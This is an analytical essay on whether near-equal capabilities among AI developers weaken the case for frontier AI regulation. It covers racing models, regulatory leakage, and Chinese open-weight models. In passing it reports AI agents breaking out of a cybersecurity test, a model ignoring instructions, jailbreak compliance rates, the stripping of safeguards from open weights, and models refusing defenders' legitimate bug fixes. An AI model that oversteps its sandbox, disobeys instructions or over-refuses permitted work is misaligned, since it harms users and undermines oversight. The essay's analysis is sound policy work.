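Defenders of the state laws reply that small developers are exempt from most duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. California's basic duties still apply to every developer above the compute threshold. Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that such thresholds could burden open-source projects while missing some strong models. But few small organizations can afford a training run of that size.

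A threshold might also discourage a company from growing past it, and there is good evidence of this in other industries. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that unusually many French companies stay just below 50 employees, the size at which several labor regulations begin to apply.

This incentive looks weak for the AI laws. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of every additional dollar it earns, and compliance costs $815,500 a year. Crossing the $500 million threshold pays off once revenue reaches about $504 million, so only a company that expected to stop growing within that range would have reason to hold back. Compliance costs ten times higher would widen the range to about $41 million, which is still a small obstacle for a company trying to catch up with the frontier.

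Legislators could lower the thresholds later, and the law firm ZwillGen observes that SB 53 anticipates future laws that don't rely only on computing power. So far, New York and Illinois have kept California's figures. The Commerce Department expected that updating its thresholds might limit the number of companies covered. But a fixed dollar threshold covers more companies as the market grows, even if legislators don't lower it.

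### Who might capture the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its regulator so much that the rules serve the industry rather than the public. Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would shut out smaller rivals. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also sees capture, but in weak rules. It describes companies that called for regulation in 2023 and then fought SB 1047, and notes that government safety institutes developed testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic. It says OpenAI's Sam Altman called regulation "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain.

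This record is more consistent with companies seeking weak rules than with a plot to exclude competitors. Companies that wanted SB 1047 as a barrier would have had little reason to fight it. After the governor vetoed it, California passed a narrower law with no audits and penalties capped at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 could have fined a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power involved for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

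That could change as smaller rivals get closer. Regulated companies would then have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to ask for lower thresholds, and legislators would struggle to tell which was behind a request.

A power to block releases raises a different worry, closer to Sacks's original fear. If five equally capable developers all needed the same agency's approval, officials could threaten delays to influence what the models say or whom the companies serve. The state reporting laws give officials much less leverage. Anthropic's safeguards for its own proposal include making the agency go to court for each remedy. That would let a developer contest the remedy before a judge, although the Pentagon dispute shows that courts can disagree about when the government has gone too far.

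## Whether parity raises the risks

When five developers have similar abilities, any of them can cause a serious accident, even though none can easily dominate the rest. Some people therefore think parity makes common rules more necessary, because it multiplies the chances of an accident and because a close race may reward haste.

### More developers, more chances of an accident

The earlier example of five developers, each with an invented 2 percent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, extends to any number n. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

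1 − 0.98ⁿ

The table also shows the effect of a shared flaw and how safe each developer would have to be to keep the total at 2 percent.

| Developers | Total risk if the risks are independent | Total risk if half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw | Independent risk each could have for a total of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 26% | 15% | 0.13% |

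A shared flaw might be a hidden weakness in a training method that every developer has adopted. If such a flaw caused all the risk, the total risk would stay at 2 percent however many developers there were.

It is hard to tell from actual incidents how much of the risk is shared. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. Developers who train their models in similar ways might well have the same problems, but many independent risks would also produce several incidents.

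Better safeguards can offset the larger number of developers, but to keep the total risk at 2 percent, each of fifteen developers has to be about fifteen times as safe as a single developer would be. If fourteen of them manage this and one stays at 2 percent, the total rises to almost 4 percent. That is an argument for rules that cover every developer.

So far this concerns how many developers have a dangerous ability, not how close together they are. Followers who are further behind still reach the ability, but the longer lag gives people more time to find safeguards before it spreads. If finding safeguards took a year, four followers who were three months behind would each have the ability for nine months without them. At a risk of 2 percent a year each, they would add about 6 percentage points to the total risk. Followers a year behind would add almost nothing, provided the leader shared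 what it had learned.

### Why a small lead could mean less caution

The calculation above treats each developer's risk as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might change it. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

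A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much teams dislike losing. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. Or it can reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. Cutting corners pays when

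s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

If the leader is any more careful than Δ/e, the second team will therefore overtake it by being less careful. In equilibrium the leader's safety is

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of a disaster is 20 percent. A lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of a disaster.

These leads are expressed as fractions of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save a developer ten months (an invented figure), a lead of 0.4 would be four months and a lead of 0.1 would be one month.

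The model also shows why both teams might welcome a common rule. With a lead of 0.1 and no rule, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the second team's is 0.1. If a rule made both teams choose complete safety, the leader would still win, but the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader would choose complete safety anyway, so the rule would change nothing. In this model, then, the rule is useful only when the race is close, whereas the parity argument requires rules to be less useful in a close race.

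To see how the number of teams matters, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ. A wide range means that skill matters more than recklessness. With e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Range of capability (μ) | Teams | Everyone's capability is known | Each team knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 42% | 56% |
| 1 | 5 | 67% | 72% |
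| 5 | 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 22% | 1.3% |

When every team's capability is known, adding teams always increases the danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. When capabilities are secret and vary widely, adding teams can make the race safer, because a team then cuts corners only if its own capability is low, and such a team seldom wins against many rivals. AI developers fall between these two cases, since they can test a rival's released models within hours but know much less about its unreleased ones.

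These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, and every precaution slows a developer down. A developer whose safety work also makes its product more reliable gives up less than it would in the model.

### Luck, secrecy and frustrated followers

Later models make closeness look less uniformly dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modeled two states rather than several companies, and gave the slower one some chance of winning. If one side's score exceeds the other's by d, it wins with probability

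P = 1/(1 + exp(−m·d))

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state with an advantage of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model gives the same result as *Racing to the Precipice*. When m is small, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so even closely matched rivals stay careful.

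They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 44 tons to one pound. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists went on publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could predict quite well how much longer the bomb would take, and was spending heavily to finish sooner.

The role of luck also affects whether secrecy is safer than openness. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when small advantages were highly decisive, with m above about 6 in their main example. If small advantages are that decisive in AI development, publishing each developer's progress could do harm. Sending the information to a regulator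 instead, as California requires for risks from internal use, would largely avoid that harm.

They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, which seems closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at once. The states were less careful in these races, because each had less influence over the total risk and so gained less from its own precautions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can either use a new technology at once or wait until they know how to use it more safely. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower risks using the technology early while it is behind. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the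 follower no longer needs to take that risk.

American AI companies probably resemble the moderately hostile pair, since losing a few months' sales to a rival is not a disaster for most of them. The United States and China could resemble the very hostile pair. In that case, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants for America might make a capable but frustrated China more reckless. A lead long enough to make China stop trying to win would be safer, but two years might not be long enough.

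A defender of the parity argument has another good objection to the racing models: they assume a large prize for finishing first, and if premise 3 is true, no one can win such a prize. A developer has less reason to take a grave risk to get the lead if it will change again in two months. But the strength of this objection depends on how confident developers are in premise 3. A company that expects AI to speed up its own improvement soon may think that whoever leads at that moment will stay ahead, and it will act on that belief whether or not it is correct.

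Fear of a catastrophe might not restrain such a company either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which coming first is so valuable that competitors deploy early no matter how large the shared disaster would be. One possible explanation is that a company gains little safety by waiting if it expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway.

### What developers say about close rivals

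Developers make similar arguments. Anthropic warned in its May 2026 paper that if Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products without careful testing. It added that governments might become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

The paper's evidence is mostly about how careful Chinese developers are. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations. In tests by the Commerce Department's CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Some close followers therefore have weak safeguards, but these figures don't establish that closeness in capability is the cause. The American developers were even closer to one another and did much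 better. If closeness does make developers rush, Anthropic's argument applies to its race with OpenAI at least as much as to the race with China.

Amodei accepted much of this in September, when he wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed and called a few unencumbered companies racing for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

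Some developers consider rivals' behavior in their safety policies. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that once a rival had created a serious risk, the additional risk from Anthropic would be small.

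That reasoning is fairly good for misuse, since attackers can already choose the unguarded model, but much worse for accidents. If one developer has a 2 percent yearly risk of an accident and four others have 0.4 percent each, the combined yearly risk is 3.6 percent. If one of the careful developers relaxes to 2 percent, the combined risk rises to 5.1 percent. If all four do, it reaches 9.6 percent, although each could say that it had added only about 1.5 percentage points.

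A law that applied to all of them would remove the excuse, at least among the developers it covers. (Foreign developers outside the rules could still provide one.)

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, or making a model's behavior match what people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

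He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Because the race was close, the delay hurt Anthropic's competitive position more. Investors don't seem to have minded, since ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though other news may have contributed.

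A delay by the leading developer alone can postpone the first arrival of a dangerous capability by no more than its lead over the next developer, so the public gains less from the delay when rivals are close. Suppose three developers would independently reach the same capability on June 1, July 1 and August 1. If only the first waits six weeks, the capability still arrives on July 1, at another company. If all three wait six weeks, it arrives in the middle of July, and the developers stay in the same order.

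The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the actual delay postponed dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put the median at two to three days, about 6 percent of the six weeks, and thought this was a slight underestimate. The estimate doesn't measure how quickly rivals catch up. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research, so the effect might have been small even without close rivals.

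Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. In Lifland's model, applying this rule throughout a takeoff would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants lawmakers to consider, would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty.

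The extra six weeks would be worth having if they prevented someone from stealing the weights or made the finished model less likely to escape human control, even if dangerous abilities arrived no later. Lifland's estimate doesn't include those benefits, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how large they are.

The racing model suggests that restraint by one team can sometimes make a disaster much less likely. If the leader commits to complete safety in the earlier two-team case, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the second team can win with a safety level just below 0.9 and has no reason to take larger risks. The chance of a disaster falls from 80 percent to about 10 percent. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

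This result disappears if a third team is 0.1 behind the second. The second and third teams then race each other, and the chance of a disaster returns to 80 percent. Anthropic's position is more like this one, since OpenAI is about level with it and Google was not far behind in the autumn.

Rivals also have to believe the commitment. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that a whistleblower would expose a fake delay. Amodei proposes to address such doubts by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access that employees have. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily, and he wants the law to require it of every frontier company.

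He does not propose that Anthropic stop alone. A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, explained the logic with illustrative figures. If Anthropic had an 80 percent chance of developing very powerful AI safely and its rivals had 60 percent, a bad outcome would be more likely if Anthropic left the race. But every developer can believe it is the careful one. If all five do, none of them stops, even if all would prefer a slower race.

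Amodei has therefore asked for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and for government help where coordination would be legally difficult, for example because competition law may restrict agreements among rivals to slow down. According to Karpf, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably to the September proposal. Their support fits the prediction that close rivals would accept a common limit more readily than a limit on themselves alone, although they gave up nothing by expressing it.

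### Competition as a spur to safety

Competition can also make developers more careful. When two models are equally capable, customers are likely to choose the one that makes fewer mistakes. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) observed that users already care about reliability, cost and speed as well as intelligence. They expected developers in ordinary competition to take time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued. In their view, the belief that America must win a race whatever the consequences weakens these incentives and gives careless developers an excuse.

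But customers reward the kinds of safety they can see. A bank will soon drop a model that makes errors in its accounts, but it has little reason to drop one that is slightly too willing to help a stranger build a weapon, because it would not notice the fault or suffer most of the harm. Liability helps, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that costs ten times its value. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability was vital but not enough.

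Companies also compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He claimed that after a few did so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It requires rivals close enough to compete for the same people, so parity probably helps, although Amodei thinks it works best when the careful company is ahead.

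Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic leads other companies into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the gains from the first race don't justify speeding up the second. Amodei concedes that his company's success speeds up the field. His evidence for the benefits is his own account of his company, and he doesn't say which practices spread or how much they improved safety.

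Rivals can expose faults in one another's models, and they have a commercial reason to look. Anthropic's researchers, for example, got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and published how easily they did it. Regulators can also compare similar models with one another. The DeepSeek model's 94 percent would be harder to interpret if no other developer had shown that 8 percent was possible. With only one developer at the frontier, officials might mistake a fault that is expensive to fix for one that is unavoidable.

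Parity may also help defenders, since AI is, as Amodei argues, among the best protections against careless or malicious uses of AI. For example, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. But they had a head start on attackers because Anthropic was ahead and had withheld the model from the public, so this benefit came from Anthropic's lead rather than from parity.

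## Developers that the rules do not reach

The second version of the argument from parity concerns developers outside the rules rather than dominance. If foreign or open-weight developers have equally capable models, rules for a few domestic companies impose costs on those companies but prevent little, because anyone who wants to do harm can use another model. Regulatory leakage is the shift of a regulated activity, or of its harms, to those the rules do not reach. Economists similarly worry that a carbon tax in one country will send steelmaking to another.

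Leakage is seldom total. Suppose a rule stops 100 attackers from using a domestic model, and 80 of them switch to a foreign one. If the foreign model works just as well, the rule prevents 20 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded. If it works half as often, the rule prevents 60 percent. A rule against misuse therefore does become less effective as foreign models get closer in capability, as the argument claims.

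### Kimi K3 and approval before release

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Moonshot's launch post compared it with the best American models then on sale. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Subject | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | Long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
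| FrontierSWE | Difficult software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| HLE-Full | Very hard expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

On the eight coding tests in the post, K3 beat Fable 5 on three and Sol on six. Moonshot ran some of these tests itself, and the models often used different supporting software. On some tests, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over whenever Fable 5 refused a request. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience".

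Arena's voters were more impressed, preferring K3 in blind tests to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Later assessments were less favorable. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practical work, and noted that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's general index put it exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 was about as good as earlier Chinese models should have led people to expect. It was also well behind the leading American models in hacking.

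Sacks, now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded in a post the day after the launch. He called K3 "concerning" and blamed America's own policies: obstacles to new data centers, state regulations and a push for federal approval of models before release, according to TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”* (2026). He wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules". Axios read the post as a direct response to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government be able to block unsafe releases.

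In August, Sacks wrote that an agency that tested and approved models would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He said it would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that China already has stricter rules than America on data labeling and on identifying AI-generated content. That is true, but those rules do little about weapons or hacking, so Sacks's prediction could still be right about these more important risks.

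No American law required approval before release in July 2026, so such a requirement can't have helped Moonshot catch up. Sacks's argument is about what would happen if Congress created one, and the effect would depend on whether approval delayed only releases or development too. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when it came out. If every American model waited 30 days for approval while its developer worked on the next one, customers would see that gap shrink once, to 65 days. If American companies released four models a year and had to stop development for 30 days each time, they would lose 120 days a year, and their lead would be gone in under ten months.

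Anthropic's proposal is closer to the first case, because the power to block would apply mainly to deployment. A long delay could still slow development, since a company that can't sell its newest model has less money to train another.

### From good news to a warning

In August 2025, Sacks ended his post about the closeness of leading models by calling it "good news" (reprinted in New Savanna, 2025). He was writing mainly about competition among American companies and was not welcoming a close Chinese rival, so his 2026 warning does not contradict the post.

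The two statements imply different views of how much a lead is worth. If near-equal rivals prevent anyone from dominating, a strong Chinese competitor should make it even harder for one American company to dominate. But if falling a few months behind would be a disaster for America, then small leads matter a good deal, which the first version of the argument tends to deny. Sacks could answer that a lead can be worth a lot in sales and military strength without being decisive. That position is consistent, but it gives lawmakers a reason to care which developer is ahead even if no one can dominate.

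In August 2026 Sacks was still arguing for dispersing frontier AI, which he wrote was "too powerful to centralize". Publishing the weights of a model like K3 disperses AI more widely than almost anything else, but it also makes the model available to people no government would choose to give it to.

### Chinese models inside American companies

American businesses had begun moving from American models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 came out, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On November 20, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into this shift. The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

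Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. It runs them on servers in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The chairmen compared this to Huawei. Congress heard a warning about the company's network equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is imperfect, because Alibaba can't switch off or reprice a copy of Qwen that Airbnb already has on American servers. But it could charge for later versions, and the committees found that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.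 A model might also contain flaws that ordinary tests miss, and it is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

The chairmen also wrote that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main evidence was Anthropic's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. That implies a lag of about five months, only slightly shorter than six, and Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months.

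The chairmen's better point was that a model several months behind can still do serious damage. In late September and early October, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The committees made 12 recommendations, including that Congress bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, support American open-weight models, and create an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers can tell which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Sacks had used how close Chinese models are to American ones to argue against restricting the companies that build American models, while the chairmen used it to argue for restricting the companies that use Chinese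 models.

A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American open models would reduce dependence on China but would not reduce misuse, since an attacker can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too.

### What a few months are worth

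Suppose the leading developers restrict a new hacking ability to trusted defenders, and L months later an unregulated developer publishes an equally capable model. The restriction buys at most L months, unless it also slows the follower by denying it the leaders' outputs to train on. The benefit depends on what defenders do in that time. If they repair half of the remaining weaknesses every h months, and harm is proportional to the weaknesses that remain, the restriction prevents this share of the harm:

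1 − 2^(−L/h)

With invented repair rates, the results are:

| Lag before attackers get the ability | Half repaired every 4 months | Half repaired every 12 months | No repairs until attacks begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| 12 months | 88% | 50% | 0% |

The second version of the argument is right about misuse if there is no lag, because the restriction then achieves nothing. With a lag of four months, the argument is right only if defenders are slow. In July, the UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, so the middle row is closest to the facts, though slightly pessimistic.

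If nobody fixes vulnerable software during a delay, the delay only postpones the harm. A rule that keeps a model from everyone, including the people who maintain important software, therefore wastes most of the delay. But the leading developers keep producing new capabilities, and defenders get a head start on each one as long as other developers lag behind them.

Biological weapons are a harder case because vaccines, better ventilation and the screening of DNA orders take years to put in place. If defenders needed four years to remove half the weaknesses, a four-month delay would prevent only 6 percent of the harm, and a twelve-month delay 16 percent. Safeguards on Chinese models also seem weaker in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. If an open-weight model became capable enough to help build a biological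 weapon, restrictions on the leading American developers would have done very little to prevent the harm.

### How defenders used the interval after Mythos Preview

Selected defenders got access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August. It first gave the model only to vetted security partners, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Defenders therefore had between four and five months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at building exploits. (On Epoch's cyber index GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind Mythos Preview, so for other kinds of hacking they may have had longer.)

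That was less time than earlier trends suggested. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so an open-weight developer that stayed its usual few months behind the trend would have needed close to a year to match it. Z.ai may have been faster partly because it trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practice on hacking tasks, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

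Some defenders used the time well. Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic.

Other software projects made slower progress, because once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and get users to install it. Unpaid volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had critically reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. Maintainers had thus fixed about 4 percent of the total, far less than either repair rate in the table would imply. However, some reports were recent, the ledger may have missed some repairs, and maintainers may have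 fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

The contrast between Firefox and the ledger suggests that a shortage of money and staff for repairs limited the benefit more than the length of the interval did. A rule delaying release by another four months would have helped Firefox's users less than paying programmers to work through the backlog would have helped everyone else. Speed also matters after a repair, because attackers can build an exploit from a published fix before users install it, as Epoch AI's researchers showed with Firefox.

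Safeguards can also block defenders. Sacks pointed out that K3 had fixed 15 security bugs that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Fable refused to work on, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. The security expert Alex Stamos replied that the administration's own "freak out", which Sacks had defended, had forced this trade-off on the companies. The same request can come from an attacker or from the person responsible for the software, so a filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also block many defenders. If those defenders switch to K3, American companies lose legitimate customers as well as attackers. Giving verified defenders access to less restricted models would mean fewer of them are blocked, but small software projects may struggle to qualify.

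### Accidents inside a company

Leakage is much less of a problem for accidents than for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can replace a restricted model with an unrestricted one. If a rule makes OpenAI isolate its test computers properly, OpenAI's agents are less likely to break out and attack another company, as they did in July 2026, however capable Moonshot's models are.

Some risk could still move abroad. A company might train its models in a country with weaker rules, or a foreign rival might gain customers and spend the added revenue on more dangerous experiments. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have a 2 percent yearly risk of a catastrophic accident, so the chance of at least one accident is about 4 percent. A rule that halves the American risk lowers the total to about 3 percent. To cancel that benefit, the rule would have to raise the Chinese developer's risk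 from 2 percent to about 3 percent. That could happen if the rule badly damaged the American company, but a duty to publish a safety framework is very unlikely to cause that much damage.

Accidents can also happen at companies that use a model someone else built. Moonshot warned that K3 might show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. American rules for frontier developers would not prevent a Chinese model from causing an accident at an American bank unless they also covered the Chinese developer. The bank's regulator could require the bank to test the model and limit what the model may do.

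### Foreign sellers and public weights

The main laws on frontier AI do not exempt companies for being foreign. California's thresholds don't depend on where a company is based. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, though a startup such as Moonshot might not. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose model on the European market in the course of business, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. The Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not models with systemic risk.

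These laws are hard to enforce abroad. A Chinese company that sells access to American customers may have offices, servers or bank accounts in the United States, and a court could threaten to seize those or order the sales to stop. A company that only uploads its model's weights may have nothing in the country for a court to seize. It may not even make a sale when an American company uses its model, as with Airbnb and DoorDash. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to deter a company that can ignore the court.

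Exemptions for smaller developers create a domestic gap too. Kahn reported that Amodei told his critics in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Such rules protect competition while the smaller companies are well behind, but exempting those companies becomes more dangerous as they approach the frontier. Lawmakers would therefore need a way to bring them under the rules, as the EU's definition of systemic risk does.

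Once a developer has published a model's weights, a court order against that developer can't stop the model from spreading. Websites can remove the files, but people who have copies can keep sharing them. Those people can also bypass the model's safeguards. The House committees estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

Regulators keep some control over the largest models because these models need so much hardware. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, enough to fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 chips or more. Most users will therefore rent access from a cloud company, which has to obey local law and can close an attacker's account. But GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters, stored the same way, would take up only about 160 gigabytes, which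 fits on two or three H100s. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, so the model that regulators would most want to control is also one of the easier ones to run privately.

### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prepare society to withstand misuse instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They think limits would be hard to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and that limits that did work would leave everyone dependent on a few developers, so one failure could affect all of society.

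They would put defenses in the systems through which attacks reach people, such as email and web browsers. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it came from a marketer or a fraudster. An email provider can check the sender's address and any links in the message, and a browser can block a fake website. These defenses work whether the attacker used Claude, Kimi or no AI at all, so leakage to developers outside the rules doesn't weaken them.

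The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is that defenses are slow, and may never be good enough against some attacks. The backlog of unfixed flaws shows that defenders can be slow even when they know exactly what to repair. A new pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine. The approach is therefore more convincing for fraud and most hacking than for biological weapons. It doesn't require lawmakers to give up rules for frontier developers. Defenders can prepare better if they know what the next models will be able to do, and the developers are the first to find out.

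### Rules on use

Lawmakers could regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis would then have to meet the same standard whether the model is American or Chinese. The House committees' proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work also regulates use, but more crudely, because it depends on a model's origin.

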